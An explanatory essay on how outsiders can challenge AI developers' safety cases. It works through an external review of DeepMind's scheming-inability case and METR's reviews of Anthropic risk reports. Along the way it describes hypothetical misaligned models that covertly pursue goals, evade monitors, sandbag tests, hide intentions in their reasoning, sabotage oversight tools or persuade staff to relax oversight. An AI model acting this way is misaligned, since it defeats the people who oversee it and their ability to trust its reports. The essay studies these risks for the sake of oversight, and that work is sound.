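# Independent technical help for those who challenge AI developers' safety cases

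## What is an AI safety case, and who might need to challenge one?

An AI safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough in a stated setting. The developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release a new model. Regulators may have to act on the case, people the system could harm may have had no part in writing it, and civil society groups may suspect that the developer argued for the conclusion it wanted. Any of them can challenge the case, but doing so competently takes experts, access to the system and money, and the developer has far more of all three. Independent technical help is expert work that partly makes up for this disadvantage.

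The term "safety case" comes from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the field's established definition, a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the standard the system must meet. In the paper's sketch, a system poses unacceptable risk if its yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are switched on.

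In Buhl and colleagues' account, a safety case must make a claim about outcomes, so showing that the developer ran the best available tests is not enough. They also assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, so a challenger only has to show that the argument doesn't support its conclusion, not that the system is dangerous. A given board or regulator may not start from that assumption.

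### A small invented case

Suppose a developer wants to release a chat model on a public website. The developer claims that the model, used there with its usual filters, would not meaningfully help a person without training in biology make a dangerous pathogen.

For evidence, the developer recruited sixty novices, gave thirty the model and thirty a search engine, and asked everyone to write a laboratory plan. Graders found no significant difference between the groups. To link this result to the claim, the developer argues that a novice who cannot write a workable plan cannot make the pathogen, so a model that does not improve the plans does not help novices make it. This is an "inability" argument, in which the developer argues that the system is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a template for such arguments.

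A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of a safety case. In an aviation example from *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, and the defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". Defeaters are usually called rebutting if they attack a claim, undermining if they attack a piece of evidence, and undercutting if they attack a step of inference (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, 2024). All three kinds could be raised against the pathogen case.

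A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, an outside tester might use the public website to get the model to work out why a culture keeps dying and explain the remedy in terms that a beginner can follow and could not have found by searching. That would be evidence against the claim even if the study of sixty novices was flawless.

The evidence also comes from too small a sample. If one in ten people with a search engine writes a workable plan and the model doubles that rate, the expected result is three successes against six. Chance alone often produces a gap that large. The developer would therefore probably have found "no significant difference" whether or not the model helped, which undermines the evidence but doesn't show that the claim is false.

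The undercutting defeater is perhaps the most interesting because it leaves the developer's data unchallenged. Novices may fail in the lab rather than at writing plans, with contaminated samples and equipment they have never handled, and a model that can suggest what went wrong from a photograph may help them there. If so, even a perfect study of written plans would reveal little about who can make a pathogen.

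How much damage does a defeater do? In a plain chain of reasoning, a lot. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how doubt travels: once a claim lacks support, every claim above it lacks support too, all the way to the top. But an unanswered defeater does not always sink the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats it as a marker of where the developer owes more evidence or argument, and notes that many defeaters which would be fatal to an inability argument alone weigh less when the case also rests on oversight and other safeguards. If the developer in the example could show that it detects and blocks conversations about growing pathogens, the bench-work objection would knock out one support and leave another standing. (The blocking would then need its own evidence, and would attract its own defeaters.)

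*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls doubts about the world outside the argument "contextual". For example, a developer may have reasoned well about a model used on a chat website, but six months later somebody connects the model to automated laboratory equipment. Monitoring after release is one way to manage these doubts.

A list of defeaters, even a long one, does not by itself show that a safety case fails. A challenger who wants to change a decision may also have to build a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify the decision it supports. A counter-case needs specific objections. Gohar and colleagues want each defeater to come with its rationale, its assumptions, the part of the system it concerns and the conditions in which it applies, partly to keep out frivolous challenges. "The model might be dangerous in ways nobody has thought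 of" may well be true, but it is too vague for a developer to answer or a regulator to act on.

### Who writes, reviews and uses a case

Buhl and colleagues write that the developer usually writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker, such as the board of directors or a regulator, relies on it. A regulator sometimes both reviews the case and makes the decision. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for AISI by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, replaces the reviewer with a red team, whose job is to attack the argument. The red team either returns the case to its writer with criticism or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also send it back.

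A company can run that whole loop without any outsiders. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training its most advanced models build a fair amount of opposition into the process. According to Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a second team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. The guidelines also call for auditors to get enough access to check whether the case holds. But the dissenter is still a colleague of the people who wrote the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues for outside review because confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken a case that a developer writes for itself.

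A challenger should also expect the document to be incomplete. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet produce "full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, because nobody knew how to argue robustly that such systems are safe. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the September 2026 post that sets out OpenAI's guidelines, called safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced, with an internal advisory group and a board committee overseeing the resulting decisions. This quick change in practice does not mean that OpenAI has solved the problems it described in September.

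Many developers publish their assessment of their models' dangers under a name other than "safety case", such as "risk report". Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety case from a collection of relevant information and from a checklist of good practice, because the writer of a safety case has to explain why the information shows that the system is safe enough. A risk report therefore works as a safety case if the developer argues from test scores and safeguards to the conclusion that a risk is low, but not if it only lists the scores. Outsiders can look for defeaters in such a report as they would in any safety case. *Lessons from External Review* supports this reading by naming reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as the work most similar to its own review of a safety case.

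### Three kinds of challenger

A challenger is anyone outside the developer who tests or disputes its safety case. Challengers include regulators, affected parties and civil society groups. They want different things from an expert, and help that suits one can be nearly useless to another.

A regulator may have to decide whether to allow a release, forbid it or attach conditions, often by a certain date. It needs to know which doubts would change its decision and what evidence would settle them, so a long, unordered list of doubts is not much help. It also needs an expert who is willing to report that the safety case is good enough, if it is. The regulator is at a disadvantage because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, developers have much better access to the relevant information and expertise.

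An affected party is someone who would bear the harm, or already has. In the pathogen example, this might be a hospital that would receive the first patients. Such a party wants to know what the developer has claimed about the risk, what supports the claim, and what the developer has left out. It also wants to ask its own questions and get answers while the decision is still open. Under OpenAI's guidelines, in Bu's account, affected third parties should hear as soon as possible about a serious incident in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. That notice is useful, but it comes only after the incident.

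Civil society groups mostly want a public critique. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, argue that reliable information lets such groups research and advocate for policies and standards that reduce harm. Challengers' interests differ most over confidentiality. A regulator can act on a confidential report, but an advocacy group cannot campaign on findings that it may not repeat. Buhl and colleagues concede that safety cases may be long, technical and only partly public, which would make it hard for third parties to judge even whether a regulator has reviewed them properly.

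### Four kinds of expert

People use the word "auditor" for almost anyone who inspects an AI company from outside, and this blurs jobs that differ a good deal.

An auditor, in the narrow sense, checks compliance with a standard, which may be the developer's own safety framework (its company-wide plan for assessing and managing risk). In the pathogen example, the auditor would check whether the developer ran the promised study, with the promised number of people, before release. But a developer can keep every promise and still be wrong about the risk. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case must also justify the framework, by explaining why a developer that follows it avoids unacceptable risk.

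An evaluator tests the model to produce new evidence, perhaps by repeating the study with several hundred novices or by running it in a laboratory with a harmless organism instead of on paper. Evaluators need not take a view on whether the developer should release the model.

The external reviewer is an outside expert who reads the whole case, including anything auditors and evaluators have contributed, and must judge whether the argument supports its conclusion. The reviewer has no duty to argue for either side. In the example, the reviewer would be responsible for noticing that written plans may be the wrong thing to measure.

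A party's expert may do much the same reading, but works for one challenger, who sets the question. The expert helps that client understand, question or oppose the case, and sometimes helps most by telling the client in private that the developer is right and the challenge is not worth pursuing. Readers will reasonably discount what a party's expert publishes, because the expert has chosen which flaws to stress. They should not discount it entirely, because whether thirty people per group is too few doesn't depend on who raises the problem.

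Anderljung and colleagues suggest thinking of outside scrutineers as more like scientists than auditors, looking for what nobody has yet found rather than comparing a system with best practice. They cite Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions limits only during regulators' tests, as a warning about what fixed tests can miss. They also propose an "adversarial audit", in which several independent teams try to get a model to behave dangerously and ideally earn more for exposing flaws. The teams would have a motive to find fault, as an expert hired by one side in a dispute often does, but no challenger, such as a hospital or campaign group, would direct their work.

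### Four questions about independence

Calling an expert "independent" means little without saying whom they are independent of and in what respect. Four questions cover most of this: who chooses the expert, who pays them, what they may see, and who can block publication. These questions are adapted from Anderljung and colleagues' list of decisions over which a developer has to give up some control.

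Those authors treat choosing and paying scrutineers as one item, because a developer that controls both can pressure them and reward friendly treatment. It is better to ask about the two separately, because a regulator, for example, could choose an expert and bill the developer.

The expert's access can cover the model, the documents and the staff. Anderljung and colleagues remark that whoever grants this access can in effect veto the whole exercise. They list scope, or which questions the expert may examine, as a separate decision, but it raises much the same problem, because a developer can leave a gap in the findings by excluding a question as well as by withholding a file.

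Many contracts could give a developer publication review, the right to read a text before release, and may also let it redact passages or block publication altogether. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with continuing access to some of its systems or staff. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI chose the four and that, under the terms one of them published, it may request redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

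The same questions apply to challengers. A campaign group that chooses and pays its own expert, and can withhold the report if the expert finds the safety case sound, has considerable control over what the public learns. Readers of the reports it does publish are entitled to know that it has this control.

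## What does it take to find the flaws in a published safety case?

Most challengers have to start from whatever the developer has published. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, an April 2026 preprint by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, is a good test of how much they can find that way. The team reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, working almost entirely from public documents. Before the project began, DeepMind explained what its main claim was meant to cover, and near the end it had a chance to comment on a draft.

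Six people worked on the review about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Together they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They belonged to a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, which helps experienced professionals move into AI governance. It advertised a later round, in summer 2026, as an unpaid fellowship of eight hours a week for twelve weeks. If the reviewers were also unpaid, the review cost very little in fees, but few challengers can count on unpaid help.

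Writing a safety case takes far more work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a report by the AI developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. The report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Four person-months is much less, but it covered only one round of comments.

### How DeepMind's argument works

The safety case concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that Gemini has no such goals, which would be much harder. It made an inability argument instead, which turns on two abilities. One is stealth, the ability to get around oversight. The other is situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. The argument runs as follows:

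1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
3. Therefore Gemini cannot cause severe harm.

The logic is valid. If a burglar needs both a key and an alarm code, you can prove he can't get in by showing that he lacks one of them.

The claim that harm takes both abilities rests partly on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. The claim that Gemini lacks at least one ability rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes some of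 them. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent and can resolve tickets faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In one awareness test, the model can finish its task only by noticing a limit on how much it can write at a time and editing its own configuration.

Barrett and colleagues praise the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of the objections to it. That openness also made it easier to criticise than a vaguer document, and the reviewers worry that public criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases.

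### What the reviewers had to supply themselves

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. It separates a case into claims, arguments and evidence, and reviewers look for defeaters, or reasons for doubt, in all three. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Few arguments about frontier AI would meet this standard.

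Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. Many of the doubts the team later developed came up at this stage, and reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance raised more of them. A regulator with similarly experienced reviewers might therefore get a useful list of doubts in days rather than months.

The structured review began with the purpose of the safety case. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model, cites the case, but DeepMind called its approach to misalignment exploratory in its company-wide safety framework. The reviewers listed fourteen possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation, and could not tell which applied. They decided to judge the case by the standard for a deployment decision, and much of their criticism depends on that choice.

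The reviewers also had to define "severe harm". DeepMind had written elsewhere that the term meant "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and that society should set the threshold. Leaving that decision to society is reasonable, but nobody can check whether a model "could not cause severe harm" without a threshold. The reviewers drew on a New York law and British security guidance to set theirs at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

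The scope was unclear too. DeepMind said that the case covered "internal deployment", which might mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search. DeepMind also limited the case to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers wanted to know what observation would invalidate it sooner, since developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind said were missing. For example, a model that understands its setting is also a more useful assistant. Their review came out almost a year after the safety case, too late to affect any decision made within those four months.

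Next, Barrett and colleagues built a model of the system, because DeepMind had not published one. Theirs has eleven components, including the language model, the software that assembles its prompts, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who can step in. Building it exposed a gap in DeepMind's reasoning. A language model that cannot work out where it is running may still learn this from its prompts or memory. Similarly, a series of individually harmless actions may get past monitors even if the model is not very good at stealth.

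The reviewers overstate their objection when they write that DeepMind's tests examine only the language model itself. Elsewhere they describe the model as running as an agent on a Linux computer, with access to its own configuration. Their objection still holds, because the tests are mostly single sessions and miss what a model could accumulate over weeks of real use.

The team then brainstormed ways an internally deployed model could lead to severe harm, and worked out four in detail. A misaligned model might weaken the company's safety tools, for example by making a code scanner skip certain files, and a more capable successor might exploit the gap. Staff might come to rely on AI so heavily that nobody understands the systems well enough to intervene. A misaligned model might attack something directly. An employee might make a mistake, such as testing an agent in an environment with powerful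 credentials and unrestricted internet access.

That last route matters most for DeepMind's argument. The reviewers judged that stealth and situational awareness would help a model cause harm this way but would not be necessary. They rated such accidents as moderately plausible without extra safeguards. Because they had not seen Google's access controls, they could show that DeepMind's argument did not rule out these accidents, but not how likely they were.

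They also had to decide how critical the case was, which depends on how bad the harm could be, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and how easily someone could stop it. They rated it highly critical. In the car and aviation industries, a similar rating would require formal hazard analysis and numerical risk targets, and DeepMind had published neither. A reader who thinks the safety case was only research will reject this rating and many of the complaints about missing documents.

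For the logical check, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. They found undefined terms and evidence attached to claims without an explanation of why it supported them. They also found the headline claim too strong. The claim is that the model "could not" cause severe harm, while DeepMind's abstract says "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind had already published at least ten of the defeaters on the reviewers' list but left them unanswered, without estimating the risk each one posed or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

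DeepMind's argument requires Gemini to lack only one of two abilities, situational awareness or stealth. The reviewers' most interesting logical objection is that either ability might be enough to cause harm. They suggest that a model with situational awareness but little stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight, and that a stealthy model without situational awareness could get what it needed from its prompt. If so, DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacks both abilities. Even that would not rule out harm through an employee's mistake, which requires neither.

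### Do the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital examples work?

To test the theory that severe harm requires both abilities, the reviewers looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused great damage without unusual stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The reviewers attributed the damage in both cases to access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary controls.

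Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it is not a counter-example by their own standard. It does show how quickly software can cause unintended damage.

The CrowdStrike outage passes the threshold and contradicts one of DeepMind's supporting claims as written: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". But the outage was an accident, so DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm, and that an accident is poor evidence of how much stealth a saboteur needs.

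Whether this reply works depends on which claim DeepMind wants to defend. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded the headline claim broadly on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Accidents count against that assumption, and the CrowdStrike outage is a good counter-example.

The CrowdStrike outage is weaker evidence against a narrower claim about scheming. Somebody could have caused it deliberately without exceptional stealth, by submitting the same faulty file and calling it a mistake. But a saboteur could not have relied on the controls failing that day. Software companies release enormous numbers of changes, and very few end in disaster, so a clumsy saboteur would probably fail and might get caught. The example therefore undermines "could not" much more than "almost certainly incapable". Settling the narrower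 claim would require knowing how often harmful changes get past review at Google, and neither DeepMind nor the reviewers give a figure.

The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion, far above the threshold, after a trader working under ordinary oversight deliberately hid enormous unauthorised bets. DeepMind might answer that anyone who managed this must have had top human-level stealth, but it never defined that term precisely. If success proves that someone had the ability, no counter-example could count against the theory.

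The reviewers also checked the sources DeepMind cited, which anyone who can read those papers could do. This check may have produced their most secure finding, because it doesn't rely on a standard borrowed from another industry. DeepMind labelled the need for situational awareness "expert consensus" and cited two works for it, but one of them also discusses alignment failures that don't require situational awareness. For the claim about human oversight, DeepMind listed "threat modelling and examples" as its evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

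### How strong is the evidence from the tests?

A model's failure on a stealth test is good evidence that it lacks stealth only if a stealthy model would probably have passed. The reviewers' approach, based on confirmation theory, compares how likely a result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model without stealth fails a test 95% of the time, and that a stealthy model fails it 80% of the time because the test also requires long-range planning. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks stealth by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2.

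Barrett and colleagues did not publish numbers of this kind, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model realises that it has to change a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. They also point out that a model that understood its situation might still fail through lack of persistence or skill with tools.

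The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests were really informative. In one, the model has to do something subversive and hide the evidence. In the other, it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system misses it. A third test measures whether the model can steer a person towards a bad decision, which the reviewers regard as more about persuasion than stealth. They say DeepMind's own results on this test show that models could sway people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

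They judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and that current models do not reliably show the particular kinds of awareness tested. The tests only weakly supported the claims that matter for a deployment decision, which are that the model lacks the stealth or the basic situational awareness relevant in real use. Even so, the tests should make a reader slightly more confident that DeepMind is right. The two reviewers who did the formal exercise found that it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs "were not directly useful". A challenger who is short of time could reasonably skip it and ask, for each test, what else might explain the result.

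### Turning objections into counter-cases

The reviewers developed three counter-cases. In one, they argue that DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests. They give six reasons and say that any one would be enough if it were strong enough, which is doubtful for some of them. For example, the narrowness of the awareness tests does not weaken the evidence about stealth, and DeepMind's case requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities. The objection would defeat the case only in combination with the reviewers' separate argument that DeepMind must show that the model lacks both.

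Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to avoid looking dangerous, is a more serious problem because it could affect every test. The reviewers complain that Google DeepMind offered no proof that it had not happened. Nobody can prove that, but a developer can look for signs of it. DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes automated checks and a manual reading of transcripts. DeepMind found several transcripts in which the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but no examples of sandbagging. The report came out five months before the review, which does not cite it. It answers only part of the objection, because it concerns a later model and because a model that was good at sandbagging might leave no sign of it in a transcript.

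The same counter-case uses a demanding standard from safety engineering, a failure probability of around one in a billion. An engineer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident of a rate that low from testing alone. The reviewers are right that sixteen tests don't come close. But the aviation industry applies such figures to each hour of flight, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent unit would be for a general-purpose model.

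Another counter-case, probably the strongest of the three, is against the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than anyone can read, and many copies of a model can share the same fault. Human reviewers also get tired and come to trust the system too much. If AI writes some of the monitoring software, a misaligned model could sabotage the oversight itself. DeepMind had acknowledged several of these differences between AI systems and employees, but its argument still depends on the comparison.

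The remaining counter-case is that testing a product is not enough without assurance about the organisation behind it. A developer also needs to control changes to the model, protect its testing systems from interference and give somebody the authority to stop a release. This is sound advice, but outsiders with only public documents can show that DeepMind's safety case does not describe such arrangements, not that Google lacks them.

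### Did the safety case support a real decision?

The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide anything, but its report on Gemini 3 Pro offers a clue. In it, DeepMind repeats that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, calls the approach exploratory, and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. But outside testers had found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", and DeepMind's experts concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

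So DeepMind used the inability argument to discount a worrying finding about a model it then released. DeepMind also based the release on test results in several other risk areas, and the model was not the one in the original case. Even so, this use of the argument makes the reviewers' decision to apply a deployment standard look more reasonable than the word "exploratory" would suggest.

DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain that DeepMind's safety team uses the tests to assess what a model can do without monitoring and whether it can evade monitors on tasks that require difficult reasoning, but they do not mention the review. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. Shah and Farquhar say tracked capability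 levels are for less severe risks and carry lighter governance obligations. Google DeepMind dates that version of the framework to 17 April 2026, six days before the date on the preprint, so it was not a response to the published review.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the review. It covers one safety case, and no second team has checked whether it would raise the same objections. The reviewers assessed the value of their own work, using a method that one of them helped to create. They also followed the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in setting out to show that the system was unsafe, which helps to counter the developer's bias but can introduce another. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper on its 2026 site, but the listing doesn't show how closely anyone refereed it. The reviewers say that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field and are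 not unique to DeepMind.

### What to ask a developer for

A good part of the four person-months went on building substitutes for documents that DeepMind had not published. With closer contact, Barrett and colleagues write, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it. A challenger should therefore ask for documents before starting any detailed analysis. This list, adapted from the reviewers' recommendations to developers, begins with what a challenger needs in order to tell whether the rest is relevant:

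- The decision that the safety case supports, or a plain statement that it is only research.
- The whole argument in a structured form, with defined terms, the evidence for each claim and the reasoning that connects them.
- A description of the exact system, including the model version, its tools and memory, who will use it, what it can access and who can stop it.
- A log of hazards and an analysis of the routes to severe harm, including human error, with reasons to think that nothing important is missing.
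- An assessment of how severe the harm could be, who or what is exposed to it and how easily people could control it, together with a numerical target for the risk.
- The full design of each test, including prompts, tools, pass marks, human comparisons and checks for sandbagging, and the reasons for thinking that the results carry over to real use.
- Evidence that oversight works in practice, such as logs, outputs from monitors and examples of near misses.
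- The developer's own list of defeaters and of the weakest parts of its case, with an estimate of each remaining risk and a reason for accepting it.
- An expiry date, and the changes to the model or its use that would end the case's validity sooner.
- Answers to follow-up questions and, where possible, a chance to run independent tests on the system.
- For anything the developer keeps confidential, a statement that it exists and what part it plays in the argument, with controlled access for trusted reviewers. METR had access of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, including unredacted drafts and evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

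## What can a reviewer establish with confidential evidence?

The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case from public documents could often say only that something was missing, whereas METR has been able to ask for missing information. Between August 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments that its models posed little catastrophic risk, each time using material Anthropic had not published. METR accepted the conclusion in all three reviews, but in the last it also found that Anthropic's evidence did not support it.

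### What METR learned by asking

The first of these, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act against their developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk very low but not negligible. METR received the unredacted report, an internal team's review of it, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

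METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or explain each one. Several concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. People and automated monitors can read this reasoning for signs of trouble, so it matters whether training has penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. A model trained that way may learn to hide its bad intentions while still having them. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

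Nobody could have found this error in the published report, and Anthropic itself seems to have found it only because METR asked. A reviewer who received every file but could not ask follow-up questions might well have missed it.

Most of Anthropic's other answers were harder to check. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR had done only one interview by the time it finished its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into the newer model, and it could not publish the checklist answers. Under these arrangements, a developer trying to mislead its reviewer could probably have succeeded.

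METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dealt with the same kind of risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the report on 11 February, sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later and published in March. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed METR's assessment. For example, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, but that people had checked those and found them no more worrying than the rest. After receiving this and other information, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

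Confidential evidence can give a reviewer new reasons to worry. In SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, Opus 4.6 did much better than earlier models. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR responded in what seems the right way, becoming slightly less worried about the model's stealth and slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

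In a few places METR writes only that private correspondence resolved an issue. For example, Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than its predecessors, and METR thought the cause needed more analysis. Anthropic gave an explanation that satisfied METR, but METR does not reveal it. Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR has less reason than Anthropic to be generous, but a challenger who disagrees with METR cannot examine the explanation.

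Anthropic revised both reports in response to METR's comments. An earlier version of the pilot review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the post announcing the pilot report, Anthropic's team largely agreed with its reviewers but did not endorse every concern. After the March 2026 revisions, METR removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues.

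These revisions improved the reports but also made the final reviews look gentler. METR (2026) published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report and recommends the one covering the version it originally received. That is good advice for a challenger, because a developer's uncorrected mistakes are a better guide to the reports that get no outside review.

### A claim that rested on sixteen employees

The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covers a few pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). Anthropic worries that AI systems could one day do most of the research in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. Progress might then become fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or AI systems with dangerous goals might use the new technology themselves. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk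 of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field.

Anthropic starts from the claim that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. If so, the model is not close to automating AI research as a whole. Anthropic treats AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, meaning that a model should become able to automate it no later than the others. Anthropic therefore concludes that automated research of any kind poses little risk for now.

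Tests might have established the starting claim, but several were no longer hard enough for Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the model reached or approached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613. Anthropic would have ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6. The model also solved about 21 of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of programming tasks. Anthropic tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been steady, but with low confidence. So it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

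Anthropic asked the 16 participants whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it. "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," it reported. But three had first said that this was likely and two that it was already possible, as METR pointed out in March, citing Anthropic's own technical account of the model. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

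One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic disclosed this in correspondence for the May review, explaining that the person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, which METR (2026) classed as a significant issue. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one did not directly answer.

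One answer in sixteen hardly changes the total, but it came from one of the few people who had at first thought the model might qualify. METR had repeated Anthropic's version in its March review, writing that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, although it had access to confidential material then too. The error came out only when METR looked at the survey more closely.

The other discrepancy was that Anthropic had asked its staff about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software but left out the word "modest" in its report. An employee could think that larger improvements would be enough but modest ones would not, so the omission made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

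### Why the survey cannot show that a risk is very low

The lowest answer an employee could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 would have ticked that box whether they privately put the chance at 40% or at one in ten thousand, so Anthropic's survey could not distinguish between these two cases. METR rated this a significant issue.

Surveying more people would not fix this problem, because sixteen thousand employees who all thought the chance was 40% would tick the same box. A small sample causes a different problem, which METR rated as minor. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees holds a view, the share of all employees who hold it could still be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. That figure only limits how common the view is, and is not evidence of whether the view is right.

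Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied that the model was more capable. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, in a way that made the model look weaker, but nobody asked them. The follow-ups could therefore only reduce the number of worrying answers. METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and rated this as minor as well.

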